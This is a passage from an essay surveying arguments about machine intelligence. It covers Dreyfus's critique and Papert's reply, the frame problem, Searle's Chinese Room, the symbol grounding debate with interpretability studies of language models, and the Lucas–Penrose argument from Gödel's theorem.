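Dreyfus expected progress in the simple formal area. For the non-formal and complex formal areas, he recommended that people and computers work together. In chess, for instance, a player would spot the interesting part of the board and a machine would count out the moves. He thought significant progress by machines alone would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example.

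Digital computers have since crossed this boundary. They play chess and Go better than any human, and they translate ordinary prose and recognise distorted pictures well enough for people to rely on them daily. The advances in language and pictures came from trained networks, not from the written rules Dreyfus was attacking, and a defender can cite this in his favour. The same defence does not work for chess, because Deep Blue won in 1997 mainly by counting out enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with a formula that people had adjusted by hand, the approach Dreyfus thought was near its limit.

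### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, drafted a long and very rude answer, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of two recurring fallacies and a good deal of technical ignorance.

Papert called the first of these the superhuman human fallacy. Dreyfus had complained that a machine at the races would sometimes miss a decisive fact and do worse than an intelligent person. But a person will also miss the goldenrod, and will sometimes do worse than another person or even a machine. Neither finite machines nor people can consider infinitely many facts, so if intelligence means never overlooking anything relevant, people don't have it either.

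His name for the other fallacy was the unthinkable fallacy, which consists in declaring a procedure impossible because you can't think how it would go. Against the circle of words and context, Papert offered a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Any schoolchild can use these two equations together to find that x is 100 and y is 1. By Dreyfus's reasoning nobody could solve them, since we would need each number before we could find the other. A computer can store the letter x as a definite symbol while the number it stands for is still undecided. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. For example, the factorial of a number is that number times the factorial of the number below it, and the factorial of 0 is 1. This is not a vicious circle, because each step brings the calculation closer to 0, where it stops. Papert thought that a programmer could define "danger"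 in chess in the same way, or leave it partly undefined, exactly as Dreyfus said people did.

Papert also gave counterexamples. Dreyfus had written that a machine scanning the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, would register the lines as equal. Papert knew of programs that made an error in the same direction as people do. Dreyfus had also said that a machine could not see an outline cube as facing first one way and then the other. Papert answered that a program by Adolfo Guzman, which divided line drawings into separate solid objects, could easily be made to do this.

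Papert asked what it meant to say that two brothers with a family resemblance have no "exactly similar" trait. If their noses have to match perfectly, even two photographs of one man share no trait, and no program requires such a match. If the noses need only be roughly alike, a program can measure them. He answered the claim that people know what is essential by saying that they know it when they know the subject. He suggested comparing a chess program with a human beginner to see whether the program played badly because it was a computer or because it was "an *ignorant* computer".

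Dreyfus's division between simple and complex formal systems rested partly on an arithmetic mistake. He classed checkers as simple because a machine could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert took the average number of legal moves in a position to be seven, which gives 7²⁰ sequences of twenty moves, or about 80,000 million million. A machine that examined a million of them every second would need roughly 2,500 years. So checkers programs, like chess programs, did not examine every possible line of play. The difference between the two games was one of degree, and Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

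He added that how thinking feels cannot settle what machines can do. A clear blue sky looks continuous even though separate cells in the retina register it, so thought might also feel smooth while consisting of separate steps. He also pressed Dreyfus on where the boundary for machines lay. In 1967 a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, also at MIT, had beaten Dreyfus. If such play did not count as a significant development, the boundary lay somewhere beyond ordinary human ability and researchers had no reason to worry about it. If it did count, Dreyfus's way of finding the boundary had already failed once.

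Papert and Dreyfus's dispute rested on a disagreement about what intelligence is. Papert thought Dreyfus believed in a special faculty of the brain. Papert himself believed that intelligence comes from a great deal of knowledge and the operations a system performs on it. He concluded that a truly intelligent system would have to be very large, and that the failure of small experiments proved nothing.

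Papert was right that Dreyfus had not shown any of these things to be impossible. But the programs he cited worked in tiny worlds where people had already settled what was relevant. Guzman's program handled only drawings of solid blocks. Daniel Bobrow's could read stories about Jane's and Mary's ages because it treated every story as an algebra problem. The pair of equations has the same weakness, because somebody has already chosen the two unknowns and written down how they are related. The person at the races does not know in advance what the unknowns are. Papert's answer to the circle is much better than his answer to the problem of relevance.

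### The assumptions behind the optimism

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) asked why researchers stayed confident despite what he saw as poor results. He traced their confidence to a very old wish to turn all knowledge into explicit rules. Socrates had demanded from Euthyphro a standard by which anyone could judge whether an action was pious. Leibniz hoped that people would settle disputes by calculating, and he thought the unwritten skill of craftsmen was "at bottom just another theory". Dreyfus thought Leibniz was wrong about the craftsmen, and that AI had inherited the error in the form of four assumptions.

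The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer. It seemed plausible because a nerve cell either fires or does not, like a switch that is on or off. Dreyfus pointed out that this does not make the brain digital. Each element in a digital machine stands for a definite piece of information, whereas the information in the brain seemed to lie in how often cells fire, which varies continuously. He was probably right, but he went on to say that biology counted against using digital computers to produce intelligence. That does not follow, because digital computers can approximate continuous quantities, as Turing had already pointed out in 1950 with his example of the differential analyser.

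The psychological assumption is that the mind, whatever the brain is like, works by running a program that compares, classifies and searches through lists. Dreyfus complained that psychologists switched between two meanings of "information". In ordinary speech, information means something, but in the mathematical theory Claude Shannon developed for telephone engineers, a string of nonsense can carry as much information as a proverb. So the mind could take in meaningful facts without handling coded symbols. Equations can describe what the brain does, but this does not show that the mind runs a program, because a brain could fit the equations without solving them, as a planet does.

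Dreyfus was also unimpressed by the evidence from thinking aloud. Newell and Simon had claimed a complete explanation of one student's behaviour "with five exceptions of varying degrees of seriousness". In his 1965 paper, Dreyfus asked what people would have thought of Galileo if his law of falling bodies had held for everything except five objects. The comparison is a little unfair, since a first theory of something as complicated as problem-solving will have gaps. But these gaps mattered because the researchers filled them with unconscious steps, and their main reason for assuming those steps was the theory itself.

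Someone could drop both assumptions and still expect AI to succeed. Brey describes the epistemological assumption as the belief that context-free rules can express everything people understand, even if people do not use those rules themselves. A programmer who had the rules could then reproduce intelligent behaviour without copying the mind. Dreyfus replied that linguists had found rules for which sentences are grammatical, but none for using a sentence aptly. He improved on Bar-Hillel's example with the sentence "The idea is in the pen", which makes sense when people are discussing promising authors. A machine with rules about which objects fit into which pens could not interpret it, and adding a rule for authors would only restart the regress of rules.

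The ontological assumption is that the world itself consists of separate, definite facts, each of which we can state without mentioning the others. Any attempt to store common sense as a list of facts depends on this assumption. Minsky had guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand items of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and he told doubters to multiply by ten. Dreyfus thought the number did not matter, because a machine with a million facts would still have to find the few that are relevant now. Which facts are relevant depends on the kind of situation the machine is in, but to recognise the situation it must already pick out the relevant facts.

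### Body, situation and needs

Dreyfus took his account of how people recognise what is relevant from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, philosophers who tried to describe experience as it is before anyone theorises about it. Heidegger's best-known example is a carpenter with a hammer. She reaches for it in the course of her work and understands it by its connection to the nails, the boards and the house she is building. She doesn't first perceive a wooden rod with a lump of metal on it and then work out its use. She looks at it as an object with a weight and a shape only if it breaks. Dreyfus drew the general lesson that a person experiences things "as already interrelated and full of meaning", and so doesn't have to pick out the relevant facts from a collection of neutral ones.

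Dreyfus took from Merleau-Ponty the idea that this depends on having a body. Someone looking at a painting moves closer or further away until it looks right, without knowing the distance or having a rule for it. What our bodies are ready to do also determines how our surroundings look. A chair looks like something to sit on because we have knees and get tired. Our needs affect what we notice too, so a hungry person walking down a street notices the bakery. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who wrote the preface to the 1972 book, found it curious that these arguments made computers look limited "not so much by being mindless, as by having no body".

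This describes very well what it is like to cope with the world, but it is harder to say what it proves about machines. Language models have no bodies and never get hungry, yet they usually pick out what matters in a question about chairs or bakeries. A defender can answer that they learned from text written by people who do have bodies. That seems right, but it concedes that a system without a body can use what people have learned through theirs. The argument is stronger for physical skill. In 1967 Dreyfus argued that a computer-controlled arm would be too slow for table tennis, and Papert replied that speed was a routine engineering problem. The problem was soluble, but solving it took more than fifty years. In 2024 a robot arm at Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against human players, though it lost to all the advanced ones.

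### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a version of the relevance problem from the other side, as logicians trying to make a machine reason about its own actions. They called it the frame problem. Suppose that a household robot has these facts in its memory:

- The tray is in the kitchen.
- The cup is in the kitchen, on the tray.
- The lamp is on.

The robot also has a rule that anything it carries somewhere is then in the new place. After it carries the tray into the garden, it can deduce that the tray is there, but not that the lamp is still on, because it has no rule that carrying a tray leaves a lamp unchanged. Its programmers could add that rule. But a robot with 100 possible actions and 1,000 kinds of fact would need nearly 100,000 rules about what each action leaves unchanged.

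A much shorter approach is to tell the robot that everything stays as it was unless a rule specifies a change. This correctly implies that the lamp is still on, but it also implies that the cup is still in the kitchen, when the cup is actually on a tray in the garden. So the programmers add a rule that whatever is on a tray moves with it. This works for a cup, but a cat sitting on the tray will probably jump off.

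By the 1990s logicians could state the "everything else stays the same" rule without contradictions, which largely solved the problem that McCarthy and Hayes had set. Philosophers kept the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how a thinker knows which consequences to consider. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too and explodes. The designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of everything it might do. The bomb goes off while it is still working through them, just after it has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, which can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, is blown up while it is still listing thousands of irrelevant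 ones to ignore.

Dreyfus saw the wider problem in 1965, in his example of the races, before it had a name. He thought it arises only for something that starts with isolated facts and has to put them together. He seems to be right about the robots in these stories. A current language model will answer that the cup is in the garden, and it can predict what the cat is likely to do, though nobody gave it a rule about trays. This supports his view that lists of facts were the wrong starting point, but it counts against his belief that a digital computer could start only from such lists.

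### From novice to expert

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described five stages in which adults acquire a skill, with driving as one of their main examples.

1. A novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognise without experience, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An advanced beginner also uses signs learned from experience, such as the sound of an engine that is racing or straining.
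3. A competent driver faces too many signs to attend to them all, so he chooses a goal and looks for what bears on it. Leaving a motorway, he takes account of his speed, the road surface and how late he is, decides that he is going too fast, and works out what to do about it. He also starts to feel responsible for the result.
4. A proficient driver on a wet bend simply feels that he is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or just ease off.
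5. An expert feels it, and his foot has already come off the accelerator.

On this view, learners begin with rules and gradually stop using them. The usual view is instead that experts have absorbed so many rules that they no longer notice using them. Dreyfus compared this to thinking that a child who has learned to ride a bicycle still has training wheels, but invisible ones.

Some experiments support the brothers. They had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess at five seconds a move while he added up numbers read to him at about one a second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. If he had been working out his moves by reasoning, the sums should have ruined his play. Sian Beilock and colleagues found in 2002 that experienced golfers putted worse when they attended to their own swing than when they had to listen for a tone. William Chase and Herbert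 Simon showed in 1973 that chess masters who see a position from a real game for five seconds can rebuild most of it, but do hardly better than beginners if the pieces are placed at random. The masters' better memory is limited to meaningful arrangements.

Simon, however, took his own result as support for the computational view. He thought that masters store tens of thousands of small patterns, each linked to suitable moves, and that a program could recognise such patterns. The brothers' evidence shows that experts do not consciously apply rules, and few people now dispute this. The evidence cannot show whether an unconscious mechanism produces the expert's feeling, or what sort of mechanism it is.

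Other results suggest that the model overstates how much experts rely on intuition. In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' chess games and found that the players made more and larger mistakes when they had less time. In 2012 Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave players chess positions to solve and found that strong players, as well as weaker ones, improved on their first idea when they had a few minutes to think. The brothers had accepted that experts deliberate when they have time, but they described this mostly as checking an intuition. In chess at least, working through possible moves still seems to be a large part of expert skill.

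They also predicted that programs built from experts' rules would at best become competent. MYCIN, a medical program with several hundred such rules, is a difficult case for this prediction. In a trial published in 1979, outside specialists who did not know which advice came from the program rated its treatments for meningitis at least as highly as those of doctors on the Stanford faculty. So even if the doctors no longer relied on rules, a program using only rules could sometimes match them in a narrow field.

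### The limit Dreyfus set on his own argument

Dreyfus accepted that people obey the laws of physics. He wrote that there was no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were "sufficiently like those which make up a human being". He questioned only whether anyone could do it with a digital computer.

Dreyfus himself gave a reason why this restriction is hard to maintain. In the 1965 paper he granted that the brain is physical, that mathematics can describe physical processes, and that a digital computer with enough memory and time can work through the mathematics. If so, a digital computer could simulate a brain. He replied that such a machine would be processing information about chemistry rather than the information a brain processes when a person spots a rook. He also replied that nobody knew the equations, and that solving them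 for even the simplest reaction would take far too long.

The point about chemistry matters to psychologists, who want to know how thinking works, and it may matter to the claim about minds, but it doesn't affect the claim about performance. A simulated brain that found the rook would win the game whatever its information was about. The point about equations and time concerns practical obstacles, which might or might not shrink. Dreyfus also suggested in a footnote that a brain may not be enough without a body, but a simulation can include a body or control a real one. His good reasons supported a narrower claim, that nobody would get human skill out of a digital computer by writing down facts and rules for it.

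## The argument that handling symbols is not knowing what they mean

Hubert Dreyfus doubted that a digital computer could do the things people do by understanding. John Searle, his colleague at Berkeley, argued that even if a computer could do them, it would still understand nothing.

Searle had in mind some programs by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. If you ask whether he ate the hamburger, the program answers no. The story never says this, so the program uses general facts about restaurants that it has stored. Some researchers claimed that a program like this literally understands the story, a view Searle called "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

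### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which shapes to hand out when people outside hand in certain other shapes. Unknown to him, these people call the papers they give him "stories" and "questions", and the papers he returns "answers". The rules are so good that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, and people outside find them as good as the answers he gives in English to questions about English stories. He understands that an English story is about a hamburger, but he answers the Chinese questions knowing only which squiggle to write after which.

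The man is in the same position as the clerk who turns 101 into five marks without knowing binary, though his list of rules is far longer. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so if running it doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand Chinese either.

In 1984 he restated the argument as premises:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols by their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
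2. Human minds have contents. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and people can put it into many differently shaped sentences.
3. Form by itself is not enough for content.
4. So no program, by itself, is enough for a mind.

Searle used the room to support the third premise. He denied only that running the right program would be enough to make a machine think. He held that brains are machines and do think, so the argument does not imply that machines cannot think. He also thought that people might one day build a thinking machine out of other materials, if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

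Some critics object that a program, once running, is more than form because it is a physical process with effects. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's argument: recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The objection shows that the conclusion doesn't follow as quickly as Searle suggested. Still, Searle held that a mind needs particular ingredients as well as a program, just as a cake needs flour as well as a recipe.

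### Who in the room might understand

The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, leave the room and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

But part of a person can do what the person can't. Jack Copeland's example is that some part of a cricketer's brain solves the equations needed to catch a ball, though the cricketer could not solve them on paper. David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, suggested asking the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not give Searle's height or his breakfast. The same program might also answer in Korean, describing different memories and denying that it knew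 any Chinese. So if anyone understands the Chinese questions, it isn't Searle, and his failure to understand them is little evidence about whether anyone does.

This means that "nothing here understands" does not follow from "Searle does not understand", so the story is not a proof. But the objection doesn't show that something in the room does understand. Searle complained that his critics believed in this extra understander only because the answers were good, when the question was whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

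Other critics agree that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, but think that a computer in a robot with cameras and arms could learn. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the person inside might move the robot's legs without knowing there was a robot. He added that these critics had already given up strong AI, since they now required connections to the world as well as a program. Jerry Fodor accepted that last point, but argued that even if a man shuffling papers inside the robot is the wrong sort of connection to the world, other sorts may not be. The disagreement is about what gives a symbol its meaning. Searle thought meaning depended on consciousness. Many philosophers think instead that an inner state can be about kiwis because kiwis cause it in the right way, and on that view a robot could have such states.

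Searle also considered a program that copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man running it with water pipes, opening and closing valves that correspond to the brain's connections. He thought it absurd that the pipes, or the pipes and the man together, could understand Chinese. This version of the argument rests on our intuitions about pipes rather than on what Searle knows about himself, and brain cells seem no more likely to understand Chinese than pipes do. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in the same way. The person would go on talking as before, and Searle seems committed to saying that at some stage the words stop meaning anything. He could accept that, but he never identified which property of neurons the chips would lack.

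Paul and Patricia Churchland doubted that anyone's impression of the room is reliable. In 1990 they imagined a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. He is wrong because he waves the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. The scale of Searle's room is just as hard to picture. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or piece of a word it produces. A clerk doing one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years for each. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that nothing in the room could understand, but not a reason to believe that something does. Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's argument is sound.

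### Why no test score refutes it

Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect, so a model that passes a medical exam or fools a judge in Turing's test has only done what the room already does. His argument supports the claim that computers don't understand the symbols they handle, but if anything he grants that they could perform as well as people.

One objection to Searle's argument is that we also rely on behaviour to judge whether other people understand. Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He admitted that anyone would find it irresistible to attribute understanding to a robot that behaved just like a person, but he thought we should stop doing so once we learned that a program explained its behaviour.

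Cole's entry points out a problem with this position. Natural selection can favour only traits that affect behaviour. If a creature without understanding could behave in the same way, it is hard to see why understanding evolved. Searle could fairly answer that evolution had to work with neurons. If neurons produce clever behaviour by producing understanding, selection would favour understanding even if silicon could produce the same behaviour without it. But he would still have to explain how to recognise understanding in anything unlike ourselves.

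### Storms, french fries and arithmetic

Searle also argued that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. He saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated storm to get anything wet.

David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, made a similar argument in *Why Can't "Being" Be Computed?* (2015). He argued that no computer can produce french fries as output, because being french fried is a physical state of a particular object and computers produce only information. Happiness, he argued, is also a physical state of a particular object, a person. He described the mind as a range from concentrated thinking about something to pure feeling, as in dreams. A computer can imitate important parts of the thinking end, but Gelernter held that nothing without the whole range has a mind or, properly speaking, thinks.

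However, simulating some things on a computer produces the real thing. If a program simulates a clerk adding 3 and 4, you can use its answer, 7, to pay a bill. A simulated proof can be a proof, and two programs that simulate chess players can play a real game of chess. Chalmers suggested a general rule that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing depends only on how the parts are organised and affect one another. Under this rule, simulated rain is not real rain, because rain has to be made of water.

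Searle would not have accepted even the arithmetic as an example of thinking. He wrote that a computer prints 4 when you type in 2 plus 2 but has no idea that "4" means 4. Fred Dretske, who disagreed with him about much else, also held that adding machines do not literally add and that people add by using them. But a simulated sum still gives us the answer we wanted, unlike a simulated storm, which gives us no rain. The storm example therefore shows only that some things are lost in simulation, not whether understanding is one of them.

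The answer may differ for different parts of understanding. Drawing the right conclusion from a story looks like arithmetic, since the conclusion is equally right whether a person or a computer reaches it. Feeling ashamed for a character may be more like rain, which gets nothing wet when a computer simulates it. Gelernter's argument is strongest for such feelings, but it assumes what it needs to show. A running computer is also in a physical state, and he rules out that this state could be happiness by saying that happiness has to start with a person. An artificial heart of plastic and metal really pumps blood, and we can't settle by definition whether being happy is more like pumping blood or more like being fried.

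### The octopus on the cable

Searle's question also applies to how language models learn, since they learn from text. In the 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. They defined form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it.

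Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It can manage small talk, and when A describes a coconut catapult she has built, it can send back something like "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and Bender and Koller concluded that it could not help.

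The octopus argument has done badly as a prediction about systems that learn from text, since current language models give usable advice about bears and sticks. A defender can reply that the models were trained on many descriptions of bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. That is true, but it means the octopus fails because it had too little text rather than because text is only form.

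The story's better point is that the octopus could not pick out a coconut if it saw one. Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. His example was someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition would lead only to more unknown symbols. Grounding a symbol means connecting it to what it stands for by something other than more symbols. Many current models also learn from pictures and can find a coconut in a photograph, but Searle would answer, as he did about the robot's camera, that a picture reaches the computer as more numbers.

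### What researchers have found inside

Bender and Koller's argument suggests that a model trained on sequences learns which symbols tend to follow which, and nothing about what produced them. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the next move in millions of randomly generated legal games, each written as a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". The training data did not include the rules or any description of the board.

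The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it was not just recalling games, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. On games with that opening, the second copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

The team then trained a probe, a small separate program, to work out the state of each square from the network's internal numbers. The probe got about 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with about 26 per cent when it read an untrained network. A probe might find information that the network never uses, so the team also changed the internal numbers until the probe read a board with one disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position,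 compared with 2.68 without the change. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

The simplest kind of probe had failed when it looked for black and white discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that this was because the model records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. A simple probe worked with those categories, and the researchers could steer the model by adding and subtracting lists of numbers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, using about 23.8 million synthetic games and 132,588 championship games, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

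These experiments refute the claim that training on form can produce only surface statistics. It is less clear what they show about meaning. Suppose someone wires 64 lamps to change colour by exactly the rules of Othello. The model's internal board would match the lamps as well as it matches the discs, and nothing in the network makes that board represent the discs rather than the lamps. This hardly matters for a game, because Othello played with lamps is still Othello. It matters more for the word "coconut", because something could fit the same pattern without being a coconut.

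Othello is also an unusually tidy domain, and results from messier ones are mixed. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, traced how one of its models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. But in 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It gave valid directions almost every time, yet the street map implied by its answers included impossible roads, and closing 1 per cent of streets cut its accuracy to about 67 per cent. In 2025 Vafa's team trained another model on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its force predictions did not follow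 Newton's law of gravitation. Good predictions can evidently come from an accurate inner model or from a patchwork of rules, so researchers have to check each case.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, makes the most ambitious recent claim, that part of Claude's internal activity works like the workspace described in global workspace theory. The theory holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available for us to report and reason with, while most of it runs unnoticed. The team used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how much each pattern of internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). This picks out the concepts that the model can readily put into words.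 The team call these patterns the J-space and argue that most of the model's processing happens outside it.

Anthropic was studying its own product, but it invited outside criticism. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped to develop the workspace theory of the brain, describe several rounds of questions to Lindsey in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, after which the team added to its findings. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a commentary that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

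That seems right, and the same holds for meaning. ELIZA had only the word "mother", but researchers who look inside a modern model find patterns that correspond to things and guide its answers. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn against "linguistic pareidolia", the habit of seeing a mind in fluent text as people see faces in clouds. This mistake is less likely with evidence from inside a model than with a transcript. But Searle could accept all of this, since on his view formal states that mirror the world are still only formal states, however complicated their arrangement.

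### Whether the meaning is borrowed

Some philosophers reply that any meaning in these patterns comes from the people who wrote the text. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get round the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using content that people have already grounded. For any question, they compare the set of claims a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources with the set a reader would draw from the model's output. The output is sound if the human set contains every claim in the model's set, and otherwise the model has hallucinated. People can also learn about the world directly through experience, such as by seeing that snow is white, and the model cannot.

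The mathematics describes hallucination precisely, but it doesn't prove that models lack grounding. The paper's diagram includes a route through experience for people but not for models, so the lack of grounding is assumed from the start. People also depend on others for much of what their words mean. Most of us can talk about Aristotle only because other people passed his name on to us. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a model's words might refer to things in the same way, through a chain of use that leads back to the things themselves. This argument works better for names than for "hot" or "sour", which most people first learn by touching and tasting.

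Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that looking inside the model is a mistake. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he holds that to mean something by a remark is to have a position in a shared practice, where others can challenge you and hold you to what you said. He argues that only the human in a conversation with a language model has that position. He considers experiments in which Lindsey inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could report it. The model sometimes could, but very unreliably. Fenoglio replies that a report with the right cause is not yet a commitment that anyone can hold the model to. He says that no behaviour could meet his criterion, however capable the system, but leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

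Accountability matters when a doctor or a witness speaks, but explaining understanding in terms of it makes understanding depend too much on other people. A castaway whom nobody will ever challenge again still understands the label on a tin of food. Fenoglio could answer that she learned the words among people who corrected her, but then understanding would depend on how the words were learned, and people also correct language models during training. He would need to explain why that kind of correction doesn't count.

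## Arguments from mathematics: incompleteness, complexity and intractability

Dreyfus argued from descriptions of human skill, and Searle from a thought experiment. Other critics have looked for a mathematical proof that computers cannot do everything people do. The oldest attempt starts from a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

### Gödel's unprovable sentence

Let F be a formal system in which we can state and prove elementary facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers, and suppose that a machine could check whether a supposed proof in F follows the rules. F is consistent if we cannot both prove and disprove the same sentence in it. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that if F is consistent, there is a sentence about whole numbers that we can neither prove nor disprove in F. Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser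 later removed the extra assumption by choosing a different sentence (Koellner 2018, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*).

The proof turns statements about F into statements about numbers. Each symbol is given a two-digit code, and writing the codes in a row turns each formula into one large number. A proof is a list of formulas, so it becomes an even larger number. The claim that p encodes a proof of formula number n is then a claim about the numbers p and n, like the claim that p is divisible by n, though it takes much longer to write out. So some sentences of F, which are about numbers, are also claims about what can be proved in F.

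Gödel needed a sentence like this about itself. He could not simply write a sentence's own number inside it, since that would make the sentence longer and change its number. Instead, he started with a formula that has the letter x as a blank:

*If you write the number x in the blank of formula number x, the result has no proof in F.*

This formula has a number too. If that number is d, write d in the blank:

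*If you write the number d in the blank of formula number d, the result has no proof in F.*

Formula number d is the formula we started with, so "the result" refers to the sentence we have just written. Logicians call this sentence G, and it is true if and only if it has no proof in F.

If G had a proof in F, we could confirm this by a calculation, and F is strong enough to reproduce any such calculation. F would then contain a proof that G has a proof, which amounts to disproving G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, G has no proof in F. G is the statement that it has no proof in F, so G is true.

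We can also carry out this reasoning inside F, which gives a proof in F of "if F is consistent, then G". A proof in F that F is consistent would then complete a proof of G, but we have just seen that G has no proof in F. The result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system of this kind contains no proof of its own consistency.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that the first theorem refutes the view that minds are machines. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, goes like this:

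1. A machine has a definite number of parts and of types of operation, so whatever it can produce as true corresponds to what has a proof in some formal system.
2. A machine that models a human mind must be able to do arithmetic, and its system must be consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence G that this machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person standing outside the system can see that G is true.
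5. So the person can do something the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
6. This holds for every machine, so minds are not machines.

Turing had already answered an argument of this type in 1950. He pointed out that people also make mistakes, and that anyone who catches out one machine has won a "petty triumph" over that machine only, since a different machine could have answered correctly. Lucas replied that he wasn't claiming people are superior. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent names a machine that is supposed to match the mind and Lucas looks for something it cannot do. The opponent may then add G to the machine's axioms, but the improved machine has a new unprovable sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding such sentences forever doesn't help, because it must add them by some finite rule, and the system that includes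 this rule has an unprovable sentence too.

Lucas's argument requires only one thing that a mind can do and a machine cannot. He accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect, so the new theorems that AI systems have recently proved do not count against his argument.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose made essentially the same argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and it is now often called the Lucas–Penrose argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if the argument works, the mind is not a computer and nobody could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. It would therefore establish both the claim about minds and the claim about performance.

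### The missing knowledge of consistency

The argument fails at step 4. A person can see that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but this can also be proved in F. To conclude that G is true, the person also has to know that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this point in 1960 against a shorter version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

It can be very hard to know whether a system is consistent. Koellner adds one axiom to ordinary arithmetic, the Riemann hypothesis, which is a famous conjecture about prime numbers. If the hypothesis is false, a long enough calculation would show this, so it can be disproved in ordinary arithmetic and the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, the enlarged system is consistent. Anyone who could see whether this system is consistent could therefore settle the Riemann hypothesis. A system that captured everything a mathematician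 can work out would be far more complicated than this one.

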